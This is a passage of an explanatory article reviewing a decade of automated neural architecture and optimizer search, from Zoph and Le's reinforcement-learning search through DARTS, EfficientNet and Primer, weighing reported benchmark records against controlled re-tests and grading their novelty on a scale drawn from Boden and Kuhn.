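# The track record of automated neural architecture and algorithm search

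## How automated search works and what would count as a new paradigm

In machine learning, automated search is any procedure in which a computer proposes designs, scores them and uses the scores to propose more, with no human choosing each candidate. Its best-known branch is neural architecture search (NAS), the search for good neural network layouts. The idea dates to at least the late 1980s, but it drew little attention until Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google published a search driven by reinforcement learning in 2016. By the time White, Safari and colleagues surveyed the field in *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), more than 1,000 papers had come out in two years. Researchers have since applied the same kind of procedure to training rules and to algorithms outside machine learning. The newest versions rely on language models that write code and run experiments.

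Some people expect AI systems to discover a successor to deep learning, the family of methods behind nearly all current AI, and expect progress to jump when that happens. A decade of automated search is the closest thing we have to a test of that forecast. White and colleagues write that neural architecture search (NAS) has already outpaced the best human designs on many tasks. That may be true without supporting the forecast, because a design can win a benchmark while containing nothing that people had not already invented. Novelty therefore needs its own scale, separate from performance.

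### Neural networks in brief

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label, by passing it through layers of simple arithmetic. The arithmetic depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. The architecture specifies which layers there are, what each one computes and how they connect. Between layers, the network applies a fixed nonlinear function, called an activation function, to each number. A common one, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Without a nonlinear function between them, a stack of linear layers would be equivalent to a single linear layer.

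Training sets the weights. The loss measures how wrong the network's outputs are, and backpropagation calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the loss. The optimizer uses that information to adjust the weights a little at a time. Hyperparameters are settings the designer chooses outside this process, such as the learning rate (the size of the optimizer's steps) or the number of examples per step.

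### The three parts of a search

*Neural Architecture Search*, a survey by Elsken, Metzen and Hutter (2018), divides a search into three parts, and the division also works well outside NAS. The search space is the set of designs the search can express. The search method selects which design to try next, and the evaluator scores each one.

In an invented example, the task is to sort small photographs into ten classes, and the network is a chain of four layers. Each layer is a 3×3 convolution (which computes each output from a 3×3 patch of its input), a 1×1 convolution (which uses one position at a time) or a 3×3 max-pool (which keeps the largest value in each patch). The whole network uses one activation function, either ReLU or the older, S-shaped tanh. The search space therefore contains 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 162 designs. The search starts by briefly training four random designs and measuring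 their accuracy on photographs held back from training.

| Candidate | Four layers | Activation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3×3, pool, 1×1, pool | ReLU | 68% |
| B | 3×3, 3×3, pool, 1×1 | tanh | 74% |
| C | pool, pool, 1×1, 1×1 | ReLU | 51% |
| D | 1×1, 3×3, 1×1, pool | tanh | 66% |
| E (B with a new activation) | 3×3, 3×3, pool, 1×1 | ReLU | 79% |
| F (B with a new third layer) | 3×3, 3×3, 3×3, 1×1 | tanh | 73% |

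Candidates E and F come from evolutionary search, which keeps a population of designs, makes small changes to the better ones and discards the worse. B is the best of the first four candidates, and nine designs differ from it by one change: two alternatives for each of four layers, plus the other activation. The search tries two of these, E and F. E turns out to be better than B, so the search drops C and D and makes its next changes to E. A search based on reinforcement learning would instead train a second network to propose designs, using their accuracy as the reward. In the language-model version of evolutionary search, the model reads the code of a good candidate and writes the change.

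Random search ignores the scores and keeps drawing from the 162 designs. It is a stronger baseline than it sounds, because twenty random draws from a space of any size have an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of including at least one design from the best tenth. A search method therefore deserves credit only for how much it improves on random search with the same budget.

White and colleagues state the general problem as one minimisation nested inside another. Written as two steps, the inner one first, it is

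$$\hat{w}_a = \arg\min_{w} T(a, w), \qquad \hat{a} = \arg\min_{a \in S} V(a, \hat{w}_a)$$

Here $S$ is the search space, $a$ is one architecture in it, $w$ stands for the weights, $T$ is the loss on the training data and $V$ is the loss on held-back data. Ordinary training finds the weights that give a particular architecture the lowest training loss. The search then picks the architecture whose trained weights give the lowest loss on held-back data. Each step of the search includes a full training run, which is why searches take so much computation. Zoph and Le's first search used 800 graphics processors for three to four weeks, according to Elsken and colleagues.

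Searchers usually save compute by using a proxy task, a small, quick test that stands in for the large task. They train each candidate for a few minutes on small images and hope that the ranking will carry over to long training on large ones. The score is also noisy. *Automated Architecture Design for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) points out that the result of a training run varies with its random starting weights. B's one-point lead over F in the table could therefore easily be luck.

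Real search spaces are much larger than the toy case's 162 architectures. NAS-Bench-101, a standard test bed, uses the same three operations as the toy case, but lets the search connect them into a small graph, called a cell, which repeats within a fixed outline. According to *Efficient Neural Architecture Search with Performance Prediction* (2021), a cell can have at most seven nodes, two of them reserved for input and output, and at most nine connections. These limits allow 423,624 distinct architectures. The NASNet space, also built from repeated cells, has about 10³⁵.

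The size of a search space is a poor guide to its breadth. All 10³⁵ NASNet designs are stacks of two kinds of cell in a skeleton that a person chose. White and colleagues note that most popular spaces borrow heavily from the best hand-made networks of their day. They add that a small space full of human decisions makes good designs easy to find, while a large space of primitive pieces takes longer to search but leaves room for truly novel designs.

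None of the 162 designs in the toy space is a residual network, in which a layer receives the sum of the previous layer's output and an earlier layer's output. In the notation of Elsken and colleagues, a plain chain feeds layer $i$ with $L_{i-1}^{out}$, and a residual network feeds it with $L_{i-1}^{out} + L_j^{out}$ for some earlier $j$. No search method can find a residual network in this space, because the space doesn't include that addition. If each of the four layers gets an on/off switch for adding its input to its output, the space grows to 162 × 2⁴ = 2,592 designs. The search may then select residual connections, but the idea came from the person who added the switch.

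### Four levels of novelty

*Tuning* means finding better values for settings that already exist. A result counts as tuning if a list of values for known hyperparameters describes it completely. Candidate E, for example, differs from B in one such value.

*Recombination* puts known parts together in a new arrangement. A result qualifies if each part can be traced to earlier literature and only the arrangement has no precedent.

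A *new component* is a working mechanism not previously in the literature. A thorough check of earlier work must find no predecessor, and the gain must survive at larger scale, since a mechanism that helps only four-layer networks on small photographs mostly reflects the proxy task. Any search can return only what its space can express, so credit for the mechanism depends on the size of the building blocks the space provided. If the space offered "add the input back" as a single option, a human supplied the mechanism. If it offered only additions and multiplications, and the search combined them into that pattern, the search discovered it. When the space is every program in a general language such as Python, it can express any mechanism but provides almost none ready-made, so the judgment depends almost entirely on the check for predecessors.

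A *new paradigm* changes a core assumption about how systems learn or compute, and later work builds on it. The evidence for the second condition is that people with no stake in the idea adopt it and start working on problems it opened up. The inventors cannot establish this with their own experiments.

The levels rank kinds of novelty and are a poor guide to value, since a tuned setting can save more computing time than a new component.

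### Boden and Kuhn

The scale resembles a distinction that Margaret Boden, a British cognitive scientist, drew between three kinds of creativity. *Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009) describes combinational creativity as joining familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump. Exploratory creativity searches within a space of ideas defined by a set of rules. Transformational creativity changes one of the rules, which makes previously impossible ideas possible. Her example is Kekulé's proposal that benzene is a ring, which required changing the assumption that organic molecules are strings of carbon atoms.

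Recombination corresponds fairly well to Boden's combinational kind and new paradigm to her transformational kind. Tuning is the most limited form of exploration. A new component has no single counterpart, since it might come from exploring a space of very small pieces or from a minor rule change. Boden concedes that the line between exploring and transforming is unclear, because any rule change, however trivial, permits structures that were not possible before. Someone has to judge whether the change is superficial or fundamental, and the same judgment is needed to distinguish a new component from a new paradigm. She also separates ideas new to the person who has them from ideas new in history. A program that reinvents a published mechanism has an idea that is new only to itself. This is interesting as evidence of ability, but a successor to deep learning would have to be new in history.

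Boden thought a program could transform its own space. In the National Humanities Center's *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010), she pointed to evolutionary programs that make random changes to their own rules. In the comments on that piece, Alan Bundy, a researcher in automated reasoning, objected that such a program only explores a higher-level space of possible rule changes, and that a human has usually done the hard part by building that space. Boden's 2009 article had already answered a similar argument by distinguishing exploration, in which none of the initial rules change, from transformation, in which some do. The two positions are compatible because Boden is describing the result and Bundy is asking who deserves the credit. Bundy's question matters more for forecasts about AI working without people.

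Recent work applies her categories to language models. *Universe of Thoughts* (2025) turns them into search operations and treats transformation as a change to the rules that determine which solutions are allowed. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025) sorts methods by the kind of creativity their mechanisms should favour. These labels describe methods, so a system built to challenge assumptions may still return recombinations, and the only way to tell is to inspect its output.

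The word "paradigm" comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He applied it to achievements that were unprecedented enough to draw a lasting group of followers away from rival approaches, and open-ended enough to leave those followers plenty of problems to solve. He used the word loosely, as critics complained, and in a 1969 postscript he separated two meanings: the whole set of beliefs, values and techniques that a scientific community shares, and a concrete solved problem that the community treats as a model for further work.

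Two of Kuhn's points matter for judging machine discoveries. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, revolutionary science differs in quality from normal science and is more than a faster version of it, so even a very large amount of tuning does not add up to a new paradigm. Kuhn also held that revolutions are relative to a community. He wrote that Maxwell's equations were as revolutionary as Einstein's for the smaller group they affected.

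### Grading human work

A learning-rate schedule changes the size of the optimizer's steps during training, typically from large to small. Schedules improve training, and practitioners rely on them. But statisticians were already using shrinking steps in the early 1950s, so a modern schedule is a better way to vary a known setting, which counts as tuning rather than a new paradigm.

Residual connections, which Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in 2015, made it practical to train networks of more than a hundred layers. They arguably count as a new component, although highway networks had used a more complicated version of the same shortcut a few months earlier. Their gains held at every later scale and the whole field adopted them, but they did not change the basic recipe of deep learning.

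Backpropagation is the clearest new paradigm of the four, and it shows that a paradigm can come from an idea with known precursors. It let a network with many layers learn its own internal features from errors at the output. Previously, designers had built features by hand or trained a single layer. Backpropagation would have failed a strict test of originality when Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams made it famous in 1986, because Seppo Linnainmaa had published the underlying method of differentiation in 1970 and Paul Werbos had applied it to neural networks by the early 1980s.

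It is hard to say whether the transformer counts as a new paradigm. Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced this architecture for translation in 2017, and it now underlies most large language models. Its central operation is attention, in which each position in a text takes a weighted average of information from other positions, with weights that depend on the content. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio had already added attention to a translation system in 2014, and by 2016 there were models in which a text attended to itself. Residual connections also already existed. Judged by its components, the transformer recombines existing parts and adds a modest new one, which is to run several attention operations in parallel.

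The case for grading the transformer higher is that it removed the recurrent network, which reads a text one word after another. Earlier translation systems with attention had mostly kept it. Vaswani and colleagues dropped it so that training could process all positions at once, and this suited the available hardware so well that much of the field reorganised around the design. For language researchers, that change meets both of Kuhn's conditions. The case is weaker for machine learning as a whole, because a transformer still learns by backpropagation from a loss, as networks did in 1986. The forecast at issue concerns a successor to deep learning, so the wider community is the relevant one, and by that standard the transformer falls short of a new paradigm. Its consequences were still enormous, so a search that could produce designs of the same grade would matter a great deal even if it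 never reached the top of the scale.

### Why recognition comes late

It took from 1986 until after 2012 for networks trained by backpropagation to take over computer vision. This delay is consistent with Kuhn's account, in which assimilating a new theory means rebuilding old theory and re-evaluating old facts, a process that is "never overnight". Textbooks then hide the episode by presenting the past as a steady accumulation. Boden likewise expected that people might need many years to get used to a transformed space and recognise the good ideas in it.

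Boden (1998), in *Creativity and artificial intelligence*, predicted that generating new ideas would prove easier to automate than evaluating them. Automated search works in science because the criteria are often clear enough for a program to apply. But Kuhn (1962) argued that a change of paradigm usually also changes what counts as a legitimate problem and a good solution, so a program with fixed criteria could badly misjudge a new theory. In Kuhn's account, John Dalton's atomic theory required the oxygen in the two oxides of copper to stand in a ratio of 2 to 1, but the best measurements, by a skilled experimenter, gave 1.47 to 1. A program that tested theories against the data then available would have scored Dalton's theory poorly, and chemists took almost another generation to produce measurements that agreed with it.

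Because of the delay, the absence of a new paradigm is stronger evidence against older designs than against recent ones. Other researchers have had years to build on the designs that searches produced between 2016 and 2020, so if nobody did, that counts against those designs. They have not had that time with the results from 2025 and 2026. Researchers can check those results for predecessors and re-test them at larger scale, but it is too early to judge whether any of them founded a paradigm.

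## Neural architecture search: the records and the controlled re-tests

Neural architecture search became known for a series of benchmark records between 2016 and 2021, most of them from Google. The methods' inventors reported these records themselves. From 2019, other groups repeated the searches with controls that the first papers lacked, and found that the search itself had contributed much less than it had appeared to.

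Most of this evidence comes from three public datasets. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes. ImageNet has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Penn Treebank is a small body of English text in which models predict the next word. The score is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per word, and lower is better. A perplexity of 60 is equivalent to the uncertainty among 60 equally likely words.

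### Reinforcement learning and evolution

Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, described each candidate network as a string of choices and trained a second network, the controller, to generate the string. For every convolutional layer, the controller picked a filter height and width from 1, 3, 5 and 7 and a number of filters from 24, 36, 48 and 64. It could also connect the layer to any earlier one. The search then built the resulting "child" network, trained it for 50 passes through the data and measured its accuracy on 5,000 held-back photographs. The controller's reward was the cube of that accuracy.

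Ordinary backpropagation can't run from a child's accuracy back to the controller's choices, so Zoph and Le used REINFORCE, a standard rule from reinforcement learning. The controller's weights $\theta$ move in the direction

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_{\theta}\log P(a_t \mid a_{t-1},\dots,a_1;\theta)\,(R_k-b)$$

Here $m$ is the number of children in a batch, $T$ is the number of choices per child, $a_t$ is one choice, $R_k$ is the reward of child $k$ and $b$ is a running average of earlier results. If a child does better than this average, the last bracket is positive and all of the child's choices become more likely. If it does worse, they become less likely. A good child's bad choices also become more likely, and this averages out only over many children.

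The search trained 12,800 candidate networks, 800 at a time on 800 graphics processors (GPUs). The best one had an error rate of 4.47% on CIFAR-10. Zoph and Le reached the headline figure of 3.65% by adding 40 filters to every layer by hand. They had also fixed the positions of two pooling layers. The best human design, DenseNet, had an error rate of 3.74% in the version they chose for comparison and 3.46% in a newer one. They called the newer version an inexact comparison because it used 1×1 convolutions to reduce the number of parameters. On images, the result was close to the human record but did not beat it.

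On Penn Treebank, the search did beat the best earlier model, with a perplexity of 62.4 against 66.0. It built a recurrent cell, the unit that a recurrent network applies to each successive word, from additions, multiplications and four activation functions. The cell's first few steps resembled those of the LSTM, the standard recurrent cell of the time, and Zoph and Le had also taken the memory variables in their search space from the LSTM.

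In *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*, Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017) searched for good cells on CIFAR-10 and stacked copies of them to make a network for ImageNet, because running thousands of candidates on ImageNet would have taken far too much computation. The controller designed a normal cell, which preserves the image size, and a reduction cell, which shrinks it. Each cell has five blocks, and for each block the controller picks two earlier outputs, an operation to apply to each, and a way to combine the results. The team chose the 13 available operations based on "their prevalence in the CNN literature", where CNN stands for convolutional neural network.

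The NASNet search ran for four days on 500 GPUs and produced NASNet-A, which scored 82.7% on ImageNet. The best published human design scored 81.5%. SENet, a human design that was still unpublished, matched NASNet-A's accuracy but needed 42.3 billion multiply-add operations per image to NASNet-A's 23.8 billion, so the gain over human designs was in efficiency.

In the same paper's CIFAR-10 results, the ranking of the top networks depended on cutout, a human-invented training trick that blanks out a square of each training photograph. With cutout, the large NASNet-A had an error of 2.40% and the human-designed Shake-Shake network had 2.56%. Without it, Shake-Shake had the lower error, at 2.86% compared with 2.97% for NASNet-A.

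*Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) kept the NASNet search space and replaced the controller with evolution. The search starts with 100 random architectures. In each cycle it draws 25 of the population at random, copies the most accurate, changes one operation or connection in the copy, trains it and adds it to the population. It then discards the oldest member. Earlier methods of this kind discarded the worst, so a network that had trained well by luck could stay for the whole experiment and fill the population with its descendants. Discarding the oldest means an architecture can persist only if its copies keep scoring well when retrained.

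The AmoebaNet search trained 20,000 networks on 450 GPUs in about seven days. Its best network, AmoebaNet-A, scored 82.8% on ImageNet at roughly NASNet's size and 83.9% when the team enlarged it to 469 million parameters. The team also ran evolution, reinforcement learning and random search five times each, with the same code for building and training networks. Evolution and reinforcement learning were about equally accurate, and both did better than random search. This comparison was unusually well controlled for 2018, and it is among the better evidence that the search method improves the result.

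### Weight sharing and DARTS

All these searches trained each candidate from scratch and then discarded its weights. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (Pham, Guan and colleagues, 2018) instead treated candidates as paths through one large network. Each possible operation at each position has a single set of weights, shared by every path that includes it. The search, known as ENAS, alternates between training the shared weights on paths sampled by the controller and training the controller to find paths that score well while those weights stay fixed. At the end, it samples several paths, scores each on one small batch and retrains only the best from scratch.

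ENAS, which shares weights among candidate architectures, took less than 16 hours on one GPU. Pham and colleagues reported an error of 2.89% on CIFAR-10 and a perplexity of 55.8 on Penn Treebank. They gave 56.0 as the perplexity of the best human-designed model. *Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019) points out that no single architecture can reach its best performance with weights that also have to work for all the others. The search may therefore rank candidates wrongly.

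*DARTS* (2018), by Hanxiao Liu, Karen Simonyan and Yiming Yang, did away with the controller. Its name stands for differentiable architecture search. During the search, a connection in the cell carries every operation on the menu at once, in adjustable proportions. The calculation, which *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search* (2019) sets out, has two steps. Each operation $o$ on the connection from node $i$ to node $j$ has an adjustable score $s_{ij}(o)$, and the first step turns these scores into proportions that add up to one:

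$$p_{ij}(o) = \frac{e^{s_{ij}(o)}}{\sum_{q} e^{s_{ij}(q)}}$$

The sum runs over every operation $q$ on the menu. In the second step, node $j$ applies all the operations to the value $x_i$ of each earlier node and adds up the results in those proportions:

$$x_j = \sum_{i<j}\sum_{o} p_{ij}(o)\, o(x_i)$$

Suppose a connection's three options are a convolution, a pooling operation and a plain skip, with scores of 1, 0 and 0. The exponentials are 2.72, 1 and 1, so the node receives 58% convolution, 21% pooling and 21% skip.

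Gradient descent can adjust the scores because these proportions change smoothly with them, unlike an all-or-nothing choice between operations. DARTS alternates between updating the network's weights to lower the training loss and updating the scores to lower the loss on held-out data. When the search ends, DARTS keeps the strongest operations and connections, deletes the rest, and trains the remaining network from scratch.

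DARTS reported an error of 2.76% on CIFAR-10 after five GPU-days and a perplexity of 55.7 on Penn Treebank after two. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) listed these results beside those of human-designed networks. Two human-designed image networks had lower errors, 2.56% and 2.31%, but were about eight times as large. A human-designed language model of similar size had a lower perplexity, 54.4.

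| Search | Search compute | Reported result | Best human design at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le | 800 GPUs, 28 days | 3.65% error, CIFAR-10 | 3.46% |
| Zoph and colleagues (NASNet-A) | 500 GPUs, 4 days | 82.7% accuracy, ImageNet | 82.7% |
| Real and colleagues (AmoebaNet-A) | 450 GPUs, 7 days | 83.9% accuracy, ImageNet | 82.7% |
| Pham and colleagues (ENAS) | 1 GPU, under 16 hours | 2.89% error, CIFAR-10 | 2.56% |
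| *DARTS* | 5 GPU-days | 2.76% error, CIFAR-10 | 2.31% |

Only AmoebaNet-A clearly led in raw accuracy, and it had more than three times as many parameters as SENet. From NASNet onwards, the stronger claim was that searched networks came close to the accuracy of the best human-designed networks while being much smaller.

### EfficientNet, the Evolved Transformer and Primer

Three later Google projects had more influence, and in each the machine's part can be separated from the human part. Mingxing Tan and Quoc Le published the EfficientNet family of networks in 2019. A search found the smallest member, B0, under an objective that rewarded accuracy and penalised computation. B0's main module was a human design from an earlier mobile network, with an addition from SENet. The search chose settings such as filter sizes, layer widths and the number of repeats.

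Tan and Le then devised a rule for enlarging B0 that multiplies its depth by $1.2^{\phi}$, its width by $1.1^{\phi}$ and the image resolution by $1.15^{\phi}$. Computation roughly doubles each time $\phi$ rises by one. They chose the three constants with a small grid search. The largest version, B7, reached 84.3% on ImageNet with 66 million parameters, whereas a further enlarged AmoebaNet had needed 557 million for the same score. The rule also improved human-designed networks, so part of EfficientNet's success came from the scaling rule rather than the architecture search.

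The Evolved Transformer, by David So, Chen Liang and Le, also appeared in 2019. It used an evolutionary search that started from the human-designed transformer and tested candidates on English-to-German translation. The winner set a record on that task. Its advantage was larger in small models, and at one size it matched the original large transformer with 37.6% fewer parameters. The search added mostly convolutions, gated units (which multiply one signal by another) and parallel branches, all of which human designers had already published.

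So and colleagues gave evolution smaller pieces in Primer (2021). Candidates were programs made of basic operations such as additions, multiplications and matrix products, so the search could change the inside of a layer. It again began with a transformer, and it scored small language models on predicting text. The researchers then took the winning program apart, tested its changes separately and found two that accounted for most of the gain. One adds a short convolution after each of the three linear maps that feed the attention operation. The other changes the activation function in the transformer's feed-forward layers from ReLU to squared ReLU:

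$$f(x) = \max(0, x)^2$$

One of Primer's changes was to square the output of the ReLU activation, so an input of 3 gives 9 instead of 3, and a negative input still gives zero. David So and colleagues reported that Primer matched an ordinary transformer with roughly a quarter of the training compute at about 500 million parameters, and with about a third at 1.9 billion. They checked the gains in three separate codebases, a precaution that was hard to skip by then.

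### Random search catches up

The first papers on weight sharing compared their methods with very weak forms of random search. According to Li and Talwalkar, Pham and colleagues tried one random architecture per benchmark, and the DARTS team tried eight on Penn Treebank and 24 on CIFAR-10. Li and Talwalkar gave random search about as much computing time as DARTS and ran it in the same search spaces.

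"Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search" tested two versions of random search. The first stops poor candidates early. It trains every architecture for one pass through the data, continues the best quarter for four times as long, and repeats this selection up to 300 passes. Stopping early let it try more than 300 recurrent cells and more than 700 image cells. The second uses weight sharing, as ENAS does, but has no controller. It trains the shared weights on random architectures, uses them to score thousands of other random architectures, and trains the best of those from scratch.

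| Method | Penn Treebank perplexity | CIFAR-10 error |
|---|---|---|
| ENAS, as published | 56.3 | 2.89% |
| ENAS, re-tested by the DARTS team | 58.6 | 2.91% |
| DARTS, as published | 55.7 | 2.76% |
| DARTS, re-run by Li and Talwalkar | 55.9 | 2.78% |
| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 | 3.03% |
| Random search with shared weights | 55.5 | 2.85% |

The ENAS errors on CIFAR-10 are best results, while the others are averages over ten training runs. The best single run of random search with early stopping had an error of 2.85%, slightly better than ENAS, so there is little reason to think that the ENAS controller contributed anything. DARTS did better. It clearly beat random search with early stopping on CIFAR-10, and it beat random search with shared weights by about one standard deviation.

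The same experiments also show how much the results depend on luck. When Li and Talwalkar repeated random search with shared weights from new random seeds, its perplexity rose from 55.5 to 56.5, so the best figure in the Penn Treebank column was partly luck. Across six runs on CIFAR-10, its average error ranged from 2.85% to 3.00%. In one DARTS re-run, the architecture that led the four finalists after 100 passes through the data came last after 600. Most of the original papers had reported only a single search. Li and Talwalkar also examined 12 papers from leading conferences since 2018, and none supplied all the code, random seeds and tuning details needed to reproduce its result exactly.

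### How little the architectures differ

Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, asked how much better a search does than drawing one architecture blindly. They took eight methods, including DARTS and ENAS, and five image datasets. For each combination they trained eight random architectures and eight searched ones, using the method's own search space and training recipe for both. They measured the relative improvement

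$$RI = 100 \times \frac{Acc_m - Acc_r}{Acc_r}$$

where $Acc_m$ is the mean accuracy of the searched architectures and $Acc_r$ is that of the random ones. The recipe and the space are the same on both sides, so what remains is the contribution of the search method. This is an easier test than Li and Talwalkar's, since the baseline is the average random architecture and theirs was the best of several hundred.

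In 13 of the 40 combinations, the searched architectures did worse than the random ones. The differences ranged from −3.44% for ENAS on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, to +2.87% for a DARTS variant on the same dataset. Only P-DARTS beat the random architectures on all five datasets, and its search followed a human-set rule that limited each cell to two skip connections.

Yang and colleagues then trained 214 random architectures from the DARTS space on CIFAR-10. The average accuracy was 97.03%, the worst was 96.18% and the best was 97.56%. These differences are small enough that chance can easily reorder the architectures. When they trained 32 of the architectures twice, changing only the random seed, the rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.48 (1 would be perfect agreement).

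The researchers also swapped the DARTS set of operations for a deliberately worse one, with plain convolutions as large as 11×11. Average accuracy changed by only 0.18 points. They attributed the search space's good results to the hand-designed structure around the operations.

Kaicheng Yu, Christian Sciuto and colleagues had reached a similar view in *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search* (2019). According to Yang and colleagues, Yu's group found that experts had engineered the DARTS and ENAS search spaces so well that any randomly selected architecture does well. Yu's group also reported that weight sharing distorts the ranking of candidates, as critics of ENAS had suspected.

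### Random wiring, RegNet and transformer changes

Saining Xie and colleagues at Facebook removed the search in 2019. They generated networks by wiring identical operations together according to standard random-graph models from network science. At a size suited to mobile phones, networks from their best generator averaged 74.7% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 74.0% for NASNet-A. People still chose the generator and its settings, but nothing optimised the individual connections.

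*Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) cites this experiment and the re-test of eight methods as evidence that NAS "by and large does not work". That claim goes somewhat beyond the evidence, given P-DARTS's small but consistent gains and the five-run comparison by Real and colleagues.

RegNet, from Ilija Radosavovic and others at Facebook in 2020, used computation differently, to supply data from which people drew general design rules. The team briefly trained hundreds of sampled networks, looked for what the good ones had in common, narrowed the design space accordingly and repeated the process. They concluded that layer width should grow roughly linearly with depth. Under the same basic training recipe, the larger RegNets beat EfficientNets that required similar amounts of computation, and they ran up to five times faster on GPUs.

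Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google ran the equivalent re-test for language models in 2021. They rebuilt dozens of published changes to the transformer, nearly all of them designed by people, in one codebase and trained them on the same tasks. Most brought no meaningful improvement. The Evolved Transformer ended pre-training with a slightly higher loss than the plain transformer. The team did not tune the training settings separately for each change, which may have put some of them at a disadvantage. But human designs failed this test as often as anything else, so failure to transfer is a weakness of architecture research in general.

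### Dividing a gain between space, recipe and search

Yang and colleagues' measurements make it possible to estimate who deserves the credit for a typical improvement. In an invented case, a laboratory starts with a random architecture from an old search space $S_0$ and a plain training recipe $T_0$. It switches to a new space $S_1$ and an elaborate recipe $T_1$, runs a search and reports the total gain. If $A$ is the average accuracy of random architectures and $A^{*}$ that of searched ones, the gain is

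$$A^{*}(S_1,T_1)-A(S_0,T_0) = \big[A^{*}(S_1,T_1)-A(S_1,T_1)\big] + \big[A(S_1,T_1)-A(S_1,T_0)\big] + \big[A(S_1,T_0)-A(S_0,T_0)\big]$$

The three brackets are, in order, the contributions of the search method, the training recipe and the search space. On CIFAR-10, the best of the eight methods gained 0.69 points over random sampling. Going from the plainest recipe to the most elaborate gained a little over 3 points, without any search. The better set of operations gained 0.18 points. The recipe accounts for more than three quarters of the total of about 3.87 points, and the search method for 18%. With DARTS in place of the best method, the search gains about 0.31 points and its share falls to 9%.

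These shares are rough because the numbers come from separate experiments and a recipe may help some architectures more than others. The 0.18 figure also covers only the menu, since both spaces had the same human-designed cell structure. Small gains in accuracy can matter when few errors remain, and 0.31 points is about a tenth of the errors that an average network in the DARTS space still makes. But a paper that credited the 3.87 points to its search would overstate the search's contribution by a factor of five.

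### The case for the defence

Random search is still automation, since no person picks the winning architecture. The re-tests weaken the claim that sophisticated search methods matter, but they support the claim that a computer can find a good network in a well-designed search space. This is enough for an engineer who needs a network. It supports the forecast about a successor to deep learning much less, because people designed the search space.

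A narrow search space also makes a good search method hard to recognize. In the DARTS space, the best of the 214 random architectures was only 0.53 points above the average, so even a near-perfect method would have looked unimpressive, and a gain of 0.31 points is respectable. Yang and colleagues asked for spaces that contain both good and bad designs, and warned that restricted ones cannot lead to truly innovative solutions.

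Results on less familiar problems are somewhat more favorable to search. *NAS-FAS* (2020) applied a DARTS variant to face anti-spoofing, the task of telling a live face from a photograph or a mask. The search did better than random sampling in all four search spaces tested, although the choice of space also made a large difference. The result covers only one task, and the team was testing its own system.

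Researchers also fixed many of the experimental problems. Marius Lindauer and Frank Hutter published a checklist of good practice in 2019. Chris Ying and colleagues trained every architecture in the NAS-Bench-101 space and published the results as a table. A search can look up a candidate's score instead of training the candidate, so anyone can repeat the search hundreds of times with the same training recipe. In this setting, ageing evolution did beat random search. Tabular benchmarks made the comparisons fair, but they can't show whether search finds anything new, because they contain only designs that were enumerated in advance.

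Hardware-aware search probably has the strongest practical record. MnasNet, from Tan and colleagues at Google in 2018, measured each candidate's speed on an actual phone and rewarded a combination of speed and accuracy. The network it found was 1.8 times as fast as MobileNetV2, a leading human design for phones, and slightly more accurate. A network that is fast on one chip may be slow on another, and search can take over the tedious work of redesigning it for every device.

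The field is still active in 2026, but researchers claim less for it than White and colleagues did in 2023. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026), which mentions the field in passing, calls searched architectures "routinely competitive" with hand-designed ones on benchmarks and says that search takes orders of magnitude less compute than it once did. *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) still treats DARTS as a central method, eight years after it appeared. Other researchers use language models to design architectures, as in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026).

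### Grading the best finds

The NASNet, AmoebaNet and DARTS cells are recombinations of published operations, and only the connections between them were new. When Real and colleagues looked for a general lesson in their evolved networks, they found that accuracy rises with the number of branches feeding a cell's output. Human researchers had already reported this for a network called ResNeXt. The Evolved Transformer is also a recombination, while EfficientNet-B0 falls between recombination and tuning because the search mostly chose sizes and numbers of repeats for a module that people had designed.

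Zoph and Le's recurrent cell had a better chance of ranking higher, because its search combined additions, multiplications and simple functions. Yet the cell resembled the LSTM, and its advantage did not last. In Li and Talwalkar's comparison, it has a perplexity of 64.0 with 25 million parameters, while an ordinary LSTM with a better way of preventing overfitting has 57.3 with 24 million. The two were trained differently, so these results are weak evidence about which cell is better, but they do show that a human improvement in training reduced perplexity more than the search had.

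Squared ReLU comes closest to a new component. The search assembled it from small pieces, it has a clear mechanism, and its benefit held at 1.9 billion parameters. But on a strict reading of the scale it is a recombination, because it had predecessors. Researchers had already studied powers of ReLU in other kinds of network, and Noam Shazeer, later one of Primer's authors, had tested a closely related gated unit in transformers in 2020. That unit multiplies one linear map of the input, $u$, by the ReLU of another, $v$. If the two maps are the same, the output is $u \cdot \max(0,u)$, which is squared ReLU. However, nobody seems to have used squared ReLU itself in a transformer before the search found it.

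## Activation functions and optimizers found by search

Squared ReLU came out of a search over whole architectures. Researchers have also searched for activation functions and optimizers directly. Most of the results fit on a few lines, so outsiders can test one in an existing training program without repeating the search. The best-known examples are Swish, an activation function from 2017, and Lion, an optimizer from 2023.

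### Swish

Ramachandran, Zoph and Le (2017), in *Searching for Activation Functions*, built their candidates from small units. A unit takes two numbers, applies a one-input function to each and combines the results with a two-input function:

$$b\big(u_1(x_1),\,u_2(x_2)\big)$$

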